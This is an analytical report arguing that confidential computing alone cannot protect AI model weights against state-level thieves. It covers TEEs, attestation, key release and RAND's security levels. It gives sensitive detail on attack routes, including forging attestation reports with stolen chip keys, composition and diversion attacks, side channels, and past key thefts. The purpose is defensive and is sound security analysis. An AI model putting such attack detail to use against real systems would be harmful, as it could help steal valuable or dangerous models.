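# Why confidential computing is judged insufficient against state-level theft of AI model weights

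## What confidential computing protects, and what a state attacker can bring

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone with enough control over the machine can normally read it then. Confidential computing does the processing in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine the processor protects, whose memory the operating system and the machine's operator cannot read. AI developers are interested in it because it might let them run a valuable model on someone else's machine without giving the operator a copy.

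AI developers want to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, put the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. Yet the report listed it as one measure among dozens and concluded that security against the most capable states was not then achievable. The difference between these judgements depends on what a user of confidential computing still has to trust and how much of that a state can corrupt.

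### The path of the weights

Running a model means multiplying inputs by weights, which ordinarily requires the weights to be unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, says such methods are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI needs. The weights therefore have to be in plaintext somewhere. Confidential computing makes that place small and controls how the decryption key gets into it.

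A lab that wants to run its model on a machine it does not fully control first encrypts the finished weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage, such as a cloud storage bucket. It keeps the key in a separate key management service, which uses the key only for callers that satisfy its policy. The storage operator, and anyone who breaks into the storage or the network, cannot read the weights without the key. The lab is trusting that the cipher is sound, that the key stays secret, and that no unencrypted copy survives from training, since no later step can fix that. A thief who takes the encrypted file can keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher breaks.

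The host machine then starts a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that are never held by the host operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. Outsiders can no longer use debugging tools to watch the program. The virtual machine runs the inference code, which will load the decrypted weights and produce the model's answers. This code is not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that all parties can audit, with no keys built in, since anybody could extract them from the image.

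Programs on the host fetch the encrypted weights and pass them into the virtual machine through a narrow channel. An administrator with complete control of the host can shut the virtual machine down but should not be able to read its memory. This protection requires the processor's isolation to work. It also requires the operating system and inference code inside the virtual machine to work, because both have access to the protected memory.

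The lab also needs evidence that these protections are in place, because a dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was a protected one. Attestation provides this evidence through a statement, signed by the hardware, of what code and configuration it is running. During startup, the system computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the boot process, the operating system and the inference code. The hardware signs these hashes with its attestation key. This key is part of the chip's root of trust, the built-in keys and initial code on which every later check depends.

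NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs (the specialised processors that do most of an AI model's arithmetic) during manufacture. NVIDIA says it never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. Its attestation service checks the GPU's signed report and the measurements from the CPU's TEE against a list of known good values. An altered loader produces a different hash and fails the check. This process excludes impostor machines and modified code, but the lab has to trust the chip makers, the secrecy of their keys and the correctness of the checking software. Anyone who holds an attestation key can forge a report that makes an unprotected machine pass the check.

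Once the attestation passes, the key service hands over the decryption key for the weights, a step called key release. In the exchange Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE generates a fresh key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The key service verifies the attestation, encrypts the weights' key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it, and sends the result back. The host relays the message but cannot read the key inside.

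The model stays encrypted until this point, after which a machine can read it. The lab therefore has to trust the key service and whoever controls it. If the service belongs to the cloud provider, the lab must again trust the provider, at least for this step. The lab can instead run the service on its own machine or inside the TEE, but this is harder to engineer.

NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup. This avoids slowing down each request, but the resulting hash describes only the software as it was loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running inference code, the startup hash is still correct, so it doesn't reveal the compromise.

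The confidential virtual machine now decrypts the weights and has to move them to the GPU, a separate device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) traces this transfer on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The data cross the PCIe link, the standard connection between a processor and its attached devices, through memory buffers that the host can read, so the virtual machine encrypts them again first. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the hardware encrypts the traffic between them over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified. The host's software and other tenants of the machine can read only ciphertext on every link. For this protection, the lab relies on the GPU, its firmware and its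 driver.

Finally, the GPU's compute cores process the weights in plaintext. Sources differ slightly on whether the weights are also unencrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they stay encrypted there, but GPU memory is not among the encrypted boundaries whose overhead they measure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory, which the host cannot access. The second description seems safer to plan around.

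These protections slow model serving only slightly when the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent in that case, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings and 10 to 13 percent when training on eight GPUs. NVIDIA reports losses between 1.0 and 7.5 percent for a large model on its B300 systems. Neither set of tests examined whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid state that they assume it does and measure how much it slows the system.

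The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and remain uncompromised for the protection to hold. In the system above, it includes the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware, both makers' signing keys, the attestation service, the key service, the operating system inside the virtual machine, the inference code, and the computers on which engineers built that code. It excludes the host's administrators and the hypervisor, which is a real improvement because either could copy the weights directly in an ordinary data centre. But the list is still long, and several companies share responsibility for it.

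### Two designs for the accelerator

In the path above, the weights are in plaintext in both the CPU's TEE and the GPU because of a design choice. Memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a CPU TEE and are not under the GPU's own control, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit industry task force. An attacker who defeats Intel's or AMD's protection could therefore take the weights on the CPU side without attacking the GPU.

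Accelerators without confidential computing features can use a looser version of the same arrangement. The system attaches the device to the CPU's TEE and uses hardware controls to block other programs from accessing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted.

The alternative is to make the accelerator a separate security domain. The key service checks the accelerator's attestation, then sends the key only to the accelerator, which decrypts the weights internally. The CPU only forwards ciphertext, and no program on the host has to run in a TEE. Thiergart and colleagues call for this design in the machines that hold the most sensitive weights. Their draft requires each accelerator to have a dedicated component that stores keys out of the host's reach, and memory isolation that the host cannot override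 even with full privileges. The accelerator must also block the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and finish encrypting the results before restoring access.

This takes the CPU and its maker out of the trusted computing base, at least for secrecy. It leaves the accelerator's maker in, and arguably concentrates trust there. Under the draft, accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and that firmware implements every other protection on the chip. Anyone able to modify it could switch off the isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths together.

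The host can also still influence the computation, because it submits the work. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which a compromised host strings together operations that are each permitted but jointly leak data. One remedy is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations. Another is to merge operations into larger units that the operator has verified cannot leak data, separately or in combination.

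Ascend-CC, a 2024 research architecture, demonstrates an accelerator with the CPU outside the trusted computing base. The draft says current commercial products fall short of its requirements, and it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Hardware security features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them has to engage with vendors while the chips are still being designed.

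### The attacker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind the standard definition of the technology, as aiming to reduce access by a platform's owner, operator or intruder until that path is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether a system meets that goal depends on the attacker. An attack that costs $5 million and takes a year of laboratory work is not viable for a criminal who hopes to resell customer records, but it may be viable for a government that wants a model which cost far more to build.

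RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels (SL). A RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions and keeps the same scale. The figures below are upper bounds for each level.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
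|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart them |
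| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

RAND describes a system at security level 4 (SL4) as one that "can likely" stop most attacks at operational capacity level 4 (OC4), while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most OC5 attacks. An OC5 operation has ten times the workforce of an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget. RAND estimated that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Here, "state-level attacker" means one running an OC5 operation.

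Thiergart and colleagues use the same figures in their draft standard: an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion, and backed by state infrastructure and access built up over decades. Their main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, where a state might devote one of its top-priority operations to stealing a model because it could speed up the state's own progress. The methods they expect include insiders, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation and side channels, meaning information that leaks through timing, power use or radio emissions. An attacker can combine these methods and needs only one combination to succeed.

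These numbers are thresholds that RAND drew along a continuum after consulting experts, not measured budgets of actual intelligence services. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

Still, the public record may understate the danger. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also pay less than it would cost to develop an attack from scratch, because it can reuse tools and access it already maintains. For confidential computing, the most important part of the definition is probably "access developed over decades", because several parts of the trusted computing base belong to companies that a state could have begun to penetrate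 long before a particular model existed.

RAND placed confidential computing at SL4, "when available" and subject to conditions on how a lab uses it. SL5 includes everything in SL4 and adds much more, such as storage on a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security. So RAND, whose framework did the most to recommend confidential computing for weights, never expected it to stop a state-level attacker on its own.

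### Three settings

How well confidential computing protects model weights depends heavily on where the machine is and who has physical access to it. RAND distinguished five environments by what the model is doing, from training to running on a customer's premises. For attacks on confidential computing, who controls the building matters more than the model's task, and three cases cover most situations.

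The draft from Thiergart and colleagues describes how heavily a lab could guard its own site. Hardware sits in "Red Zones" built to US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and nobody enters unescorted without the highest level of vetting. The systems that touch the weights form a "Weight Enclave" in a single building, with no connection to outside networks. A physical cap on outgoing data would make stealing a large model impractically slow even if other defences failed.

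RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes similar purpose-built sites for running finished models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build them now with proven technology, though fixed software and limited connectivity would rule out many ordinary uses. The operator of such a site also owns the weights, so confidential computing there guards against the operator's own staff and intruders who have already got in.

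Vendors mostly intend confidential computing for rented clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer it, and a lab can use it to keep the provider's administrators from accessing its weights. But the provider's staff still control the building, the delivery of hardware and the maintenance schedule, and a customer can check little of this directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders struggle to verify a provider's limits on its own operators. They cite one case in which a third party verified such limits, for Amazon's Nitro System.

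The hardest case is a site in a foreign jurisdiction, where the attacker may be the local government, whose police can enter the building and whose courts can compel the operator. A lab might place a model with a regional provider to shorten response times, or install it on a foreign customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployments to outside providers and customers among the uses of confidential computing.

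RAND assumed for most of its analysis that a foreign state would try to steal the weights secretly. It cautioned that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services act against targets on their own soil would find protection significantly harder than the study implied. The same reasoning should apply to a machine that a lab sends to such a country, or rents there from a cloud company headquartered elsewhere. The host state then controls the site's fences and vetted staff, or can at least interfere with them, so security depends far more on the protection inside the chip.

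## The argument that it is not enough, premise by premise

The case that confidential computing cannot stop a state by itself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights stay secret only if five things are sound: the vendors and their keys, the hardware as delivered, the machine's physical surroundings, the isolation mechanism, and the inference code.
2. A state-level attacker can plausibly defeat at least one of the five.
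3. Defeating one can be enough, because the attacker needs to copy the weights only once.

Therefore confidential computing alone does not suffice against a state-level attacker.

"Vendors and their keys" includes whoever runs the attestation and key services, since they too can hand the weights to the wrong machine. The qualifiers "plausibly" and "can be" also apply to the conclusion, which is about what a lab may safely rely on, not whether any particular theft will succeed. A critic needs only one of the five to be breakable and doesn't have to say which, while someone who wants to rely on the technology alone has to defend all five.

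### Three meanings of "insufficient"

People who call confidential computing insufficient may mean that today's products have gaps, that the technology fails when a lab uses it without other defences, or that no defence of this kind could ever work.

The draft SL5 standard makes the clearest complaint about today's products. Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators vary in their confidential computing features and that gaps remain relative to what SL5 requires, including Blackwell's reliance on a CPU TEE and the lack of protection against composition attacks. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Better chips could close all of these gaps, and the draft is meant to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In mid-2024, RAND similarly called confidential computing for weights nascent and not ready for production. That judgement is probably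 out of date, since the protection now slows a well-configured server only a little.

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". It still credits the technology with "significant defence-in-depth" and recommends enabling it where available as protection against other tenants of a shared machine. RAND's layered framework implies much the same. On this view, the remedy is to add other defences.

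ANSSI also judges that confidential computing cannot yet protect data even against a weaker attacker, a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It tells users worried about such attacks to avoid shared machines run by providers they don't trust, and to use the technology on dedicated hardware instead.

The most pessimistic of the experts RAND interviewed claimed that nothing could work. If they are right, neither better chips nor better guards would be enough, and a lab can only decline to build the model or plan for its theft. RAND's list of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, gives this view some support. But a list of breaches can't show how many secrets stayed safe, because successful protection rarely makes the news. RAND's experts did not settle the matter,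 and the pessimists' claim applies to every other defence as much as to confidential computing.

A milder claim about principle is harder to dispute. As long as chips must compute on unencrypted weights, the lab has to trust whoever makes the chips. RAND's SL5 measures would limit hardware to what a lab develops internally or buys from an extremely reliable source, which changes whom the lab trusts but doesn't remove the need for trust.

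The three premises support only the claim that confidential computing is insufficient on its own. It could still be a valuable part of a larger defence.

### What the promoters leave out of scope

The best evidence that the protection depends on these five things comes from organisations that sell or promote it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its documentation for running encrypted models in confidential virtual machines, lists what the design protects against, including host administrators who read a virtual machine's memory, thieves who look for unencrypted weights on a disk, and people who attach ordinary debugging tools. More generally, the design is meant to prevent anyone with privileged access from seeing the weights "through normal platform control".

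NVIDIA then lists six threats the design does not protect against. Four are directly relevant to weight theft: vulnerable inference code, side channels, physical attack, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. The other two, a malicious virtual machine image supplied by the model's owner and an application that logs its users' data, mainly threaten the customers. However, an attacker who altered the lab's image before the lab approved it would also get the weights.

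The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) has a somewhat wider scope. The table compares both with ANSSI's account of the technology.

| What has to be sound | Confidential Computing Consortium | NVIDIA | ANSSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors and keys | Excludes attacks made when keys are generated or put into chips | Excludes a compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Out of scope: manufacturers, and attackers able to coerce suppliers |
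| Hardware as delivered | Excludes tampering during chip manufacture; covers "gross" changes such as an added debugging port | Absent from both lists | Out of scope: supply-chain attackers, including states |
| Physical surroundings | Excludes long or invasive attacks; covers monitoring of the memory bus and plugging in attack devices | Excludes physical attack | Out of scope for hardware vendors |
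| Isolation mechanism | Assumes there are no exploitable side channels | Excludes side channels | Known flaws, and no security certification yet |
| Inference code | Covers attacks on software; developers share responsibility for side channels | Excludes vulnerable inference code | Users must harden it against the host |

The sources disagree in the row on physical surroundings. The Consortium counts eavesdropping on the bus between processor and memory as a basic physical attack, which confidential computing should address. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks without qualification, and ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly do the same. A buyer who relied on the Consortium's description could therefore expect protection that the vendor never promised. The Consortium does warn of "grey areas" that some vendors cover and others don't, especially attacks that alter protected memory or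 feed the processor its old contents.

ANSSI notes that cloud providers often supply part of the software inside the customer's protected virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it, and that the attestation report may not measure all of this software. The customer then depends on the provider's code while believing that the hardware has excluded the provider. Vendors' diagrams tend to obscure this dependence.

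The exclusions establish where the vendor's promise ends. That is enough for the first premise, but it only weakly supports the second, because excluding an attack does not prove that the attack works. A vendor may exclude physical attacks because it expects guards and locks to prevent them, or because it can't test every case.

### RAND's recommendation has conditions

It would be wrong to cite RAND simply as a critic. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. It also requires three assurances:

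- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- A key that is confidentially generated and stored within the TEE encrypts the weights.
- The code running in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit has to establish that the code does not leak the weights and uses them directly only as the AI workload requires.

Today's products do poorly on the physical condition because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats the products are meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every place where confidential data is in plaintext, including the compute cores. One possible response to detected tampering is to erase the sensitive data.

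The usual arrangement for keys also doesn't meet RAND's condition, read literally, because a separate key service holds the key outside the TEE that uses it. A lab could come closer to meeting it by running the key service in a separate TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner never has direct access to them.

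A lab can do more today about the condition on code than about the other conditions, because it chooses what code to run. But an audit of a large codebase can miss flaws, and a signature shows only that the lab approved the code.

RAND's endorsement therefore seems to apply to a stricter arrangement than a lab can currently buy. Even this arrangement leaves some of the five dependencies open, because none of the three assurances covers a dishonest chip maker or hardware altered before delivery. RAND addresses suppliers through separate measures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state the missing assumption: the service provider must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for example by leaking its private key.

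### An economic test fits criminals better than states

The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks no longer "economically or logically viable", but it cautions that this phrase rests on assumptions about the attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh such considerations differently. The industry's own statement of purpose therefore acknowledges that its test may not work for state attackers, the kind at issue here.

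The test compares what an attack costs with what the attacker gains. For a criminal, both are mostly money. The gain is what a buyer would pay for the stolen data, and the cost includes developing the attack and the risk of prison. If one target becomes too expensive, a criminal can usually move to another, so a defence can succeed just by making its owner a less attractive target than another company.

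States differ from other attackers in the expense and risk of an attack and in what they stand to gain. They reuse attacks they already have, so their next operation costs less than a price such as RAND's example of $500,000 for an attack on the Chrome browser. Their officers may also have legal protection at home. A state could value stolen weights for the years of development they save or for the loss of a rival's lead, and neither has a market price. It may also have no easier target if only one or two labs have the kind of model it wants.

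States still have to consider what an attack uses up. RAND notes that using a secret software flaw risks exposing it, which would spoil it for other operations. Even the most capable states can run only a few top-priority operations. If confidential computing forced a state to use one of these instead of a standard operation, it would prevent many potential thefts, though the state might still carry out the one it wanted most.

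### Whether a state can defeat one of the five

RAND's study gives general grounds for thinking that a state could carry out attacks that less capable attackers could not. It lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories, with experts' estimates of how feasible each is for each class of attacker. The experts judged eight of these attacks likely infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but feasible for attackers at OC4 or OC5.

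The five dependencies also require very different attacks. Software specialists might look for a flaw in the inference code while intelligence officers recruit an employee of a chip maker and another team tries to intercept a delivery. RAND warns that spending on one category of defence does not make up for a gap in another, since different kinds of attack can each reach the weights independently. A state-level operation has enough people to attempt all of these attacks at the same time, which few criminal groups could do.

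The expert ratings have limits as evidence. RAND asked about attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any specific defence the attack was aimed at. A frontier AI lab should be a harder target. The experts also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, differing especially over side channels and how readily states can use large stocks of zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor). The ratings make the second premise plausible, but published attacks on each dependency are a firmer basis for judging it.

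### Whether one failure is enough

A lab cannot recall a copied model the way it can replace a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations that went into them.

Still, failures differ in how much they give the attacker. If a side channel leaks 1,000 bytes per second and the model takes up one terabyte, copying the weights through it would take about 32 years. The key that encrypts them may be only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and would leak in a fraction of a second. An attacker who had already taken the encrypted file from storage could then decrypt the whole model. (The leak rate is invented, but RAND assumes frontier models of terabyte size and 256-bit encryption from SL2 upwards.) A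 forged attestation has a similar effect, because the key service releases the key when it accepts the forgery.

An attacker who exploits the inference code can read the weights inside the machine but still has to get a terabyte out of the building. The physical cap on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose would block this transfer, assuming that models are much larger than the outputs a site needs to send. With such a cap, one failure inside the TEE might not be enough to steal the weights. But the cap is a separate defence, so it doesn't make confidential computing sufficient on its own.

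When a theft succeeds also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could reproduce a model's performance two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Keeping the weights secret for two years might therefore preserve most of a lab's advantage, even if they leaked afterwards. Delaying a theft helps less with a model that is dangerous in itself, such as one that could help someone build a weapon, because it may remain dangerous long after better models exist.

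### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that each of the five dependencies has a 90 percent chance of holding for two years against a given state's effort, and that they fail independently. The chance that all five hold is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. There is then a 41 percent chance that at least one fails, although each looked fairly safe on its own. Other starting values give very different results:

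| Chance that each one holds | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. An agent inside a chip maker might be able to steal signing keys and also arrange for altered hardware. A government that controls the site may control both deliveries and physical access. When failures tend to occur together like this, the chance that all five hold rises above 0.59. Even if the 90 percent figure is right for each, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two failures ever coincide, to 0.90, if all five always hold or fail together. But shared causes also make backups less useful, because a second safeguard from the same vendor may fail at the same time as the first.

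A fixed probability also describes wear in a machine part better than it describes a contest with an intelligent opponent, who will look for the weakest point. Suppose four dependencies are each 99 percent safe and the fifth is only 60 percent safe. The chance that all five hold is 0.58, almost the same as before. Making the four strong ones perfect would raise it only to 0.60, while improving the weak one to 90 percent would raise it to 0.86. The chance of a theft also depends on the attacker's resources. In the original example, an attacker who could try only one route would succeed 10 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for one who could try all five.

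The 90 percent figure has no empirical basis. RAND's feasibility scores run from 1 to 5 and are rough averages of expert opinion, so nobody can convert them into the probabilities needed here. Counting five dependencies is also a choice about how to divide up the system. Splitting each one into two, and giving all ten pieces a 90 percent chance, would lower the result to 0.35 without any change to the machine.

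Risk assessments therefore shouldn't use the figure of 0.59. It is more useful to work backwards from a target. If failures are independent, a lab that wanted 90 percent confidence in the whole system would need about 98 percent confidence in each of the five. That level of confidence would be hard to justify at present. According to ANSSI, none of the main confidential computing platforms has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and the scheme has no profile that covers secure remote execution.

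## Stolen signing keys and vendors under legal orders

A lab that checks a remote machine by attestation relies on a key that some company made. ANSSI therefore counts manufacturers and their suppliers among the possible attackers, along with anyone powerful enough to coerce them. A state can steal such a key, which requires skill but no legal authority over the company that holds it. If the state has that authority, it can instead order the company to sign something. Safeguards against theft don't help then, because the company's own staff do the work.

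### What each key controls

Each protected chip has its own attestation key. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip, which anyone can trace back to the manufacturer's public root key. Other keys sign the chip's firmware and its microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. One service judges the chip's attestations, and another releases the key to the weights based on the result.

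| Key or service | Who normally holds it | What an attacker who holds or commands it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key of one chip | The chip, and possibly its maker | Forge reports in that chip's name |
| Certificate-signing key | The chip maker | Certify invented keys as genuine chips, in any number |
| Firmware or microcode signing key | The chip maker | Make genuine chips accept altered code that weakens isolation or signs false reports |
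| Attestation service | The chip maker, the cloud provider or an independent company | Pass a machine that should fail, or add altered code to the list of good values |
| Key release service | The lab or the cloud provider | Hand over the weights' key without any attestation |

One chip's signing key may be enough to steal a model, because a key service that accepts any up-to-date chip of the right type will accept that chip. The Swiss national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) notes that nobody can extract these keys from the hardware "without considerable effort", and that users must in practice trust the hardware supplier.

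The supplier may also have a copy of the key. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host never have access to the key it fuses into a GPU, but this leaves open whether factory equipment ever stored a copy. Each processor with SGX, Intel's older TEE technology, has two root keys. Intel's engineers wrote in 2016 that the company kept a database of one and tried to erase all trace of the other. Intel used the database to recognise its own chips later. A thief would gain far more from such a database than from a single chip.

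The last row of the table covers theft that requires no attack on hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a lab's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy on the key that protects them, and decrypts them. Also, if the lab retires a version of its inference code because of a flaw but forgets to cancel that version's access to the key, an attacker can start that version and exploit the flaw to get the key.

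A lab can avoid much of this risk by keeping the key on its own machine. Neither the cloud provider nor a government with power over the provider can then edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights, and logging every use. ANSSI warns that "bring your own key" offers, in which the customer supplies a key for the provider to use, don't give the same protection, because the customer still has to trust the provider to use the key properly. But even a lab that runs its own key service depends on the chip maker's signatures to decide which machines are genuine.

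### How a forged attestation passes every check

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling where customers can decrypt a builder's weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a key broker acts as the key release service and gives each protected program a single-use challenge. The CPU (and the GPU, if the builder requires it) signs evidence that ties this challenge to a measurement of the running code and to a transport key. The broker then uses the transport key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights.

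An attacker with a genuine attestation key can use an ordinary program on an unprotected computer to fill in every field of an attestation report as they like and sign it.

| What the verifier checks | Why the forgery passes |
|---|---|
| The certificate leads back to the chip maker's root key | The stolen key has a real certificate |
| The signature matches the report | The attacker signed with the real key |
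| The maker has not revoked the key | Nobody has reported the theft |
| The report contains the fresh challenge | The attacker received the challenge and copied it in |
| The firmware is current and the protection is switched on | The attacker wrote the approved values |
| The measurement matches the approved inference code | The code is not secret, so the attacker can compute its hash |
| The report contains a transport key | The attacker made this key and knows its private half |

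The broker then encrypts the weights' key for the attacker, who decrypts it on an unprotected machine. If the attacker also has the encrypted weights, they can use the key to decrypt them.

Stricter checking of the same attestation report wouldn't help. The broker's decision depends only on the report, its signature, the certificates and the revocation list. Anyone who has the chip's secret attestation key can produce a report and signature in exactly the form a protected machine would send, so any rule that rejects the forgery also rejects honest machines. The signature proves that someone with the key signed the report, and the broker has to assume that only the chip has it.

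Help Net Security identifies the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, noting that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or one that an attacker had already extracted. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The standard is also at an early stage. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but the 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works. The standard lets a builder withdraw access if a customer breaks the agreed conditions, but this doesn't stop a thief from using a copy that has already been decrypted.

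Besides checking the attestation report, the lab could record each machine's public attestation key when it installs and inspects the machine, and release the weights only to keys on that list. A key stolen from another chip would then be useless, as would a new key that a thief had certified with the chip maker's signing key. The attacker would need the secret key of one of the lab's own machines, either from the chip itself or from a copy the manufacturer kept. This seems practical at a lab's own site. It is harder in a rented cloud, where the provider replaces machines and the customer can't inspect them. Some chips also derive a new attestation key after a firmware update, so the lab would have to keep the list up to date.

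An attacker may sometimes not need a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In a "diversion" attack, the client checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a different, malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects systems in use, including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. It may not affect every system for releasing weights, since some encrypt the weights' decryption key directly to a public key inside the signed attestation report.

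### What stolen keys have done elsewhere

No theft of a root attestation key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is publicly known. The closest precedent is the theft of a signing key from Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China used this key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that tokens signed with it also worked for organisations' accounts.

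The forged tokens passed verification because their signatures were real, and a forged attestation would pass for the same reason. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed logs for which it paid extra and an alert its own analysts had written. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the intrusion, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

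Intelligence agencies have also targeted keys stored in hardware. According to documents from the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in 2015, British and American intelligence broke into Gemalto, a leading maker of SIM cards. They wanted to copy each card's secret key, in bulk, as Gemalto sent the keys to phone companies. Gemalto agreed that the agencies had probably attacked it but denied that they could have taken keys on a massive scale. The plan didn't require defeating the security of any card, and a state could try the same against any chip maker that keeps or transmits copies of its chips' keys.

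In 2022 criminals leaked two code-signing certificates belonging to NVIDIA, and others used them to sign malware. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and leaked private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that checks a computer's startup firmware. The security company Binarly counted 116 affected products. MSI could not simply replace these keys, because the matching values were fused into the machines' hardware.

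These cases show that intelligence services want such keys and that large companies sometimes lose them, but they are weak evidence of how often a state would succeed in stealing a chip maker's root key. The NVIDIA and MSI keys were evidently within reach of criminals who had broken into the corporate network, whereas a careful company keeps its root key in an offline device and requires several employees to approve each use. Root keys are probably much harder to steal, but a state can spend years on the theft and recruit the company's employees.

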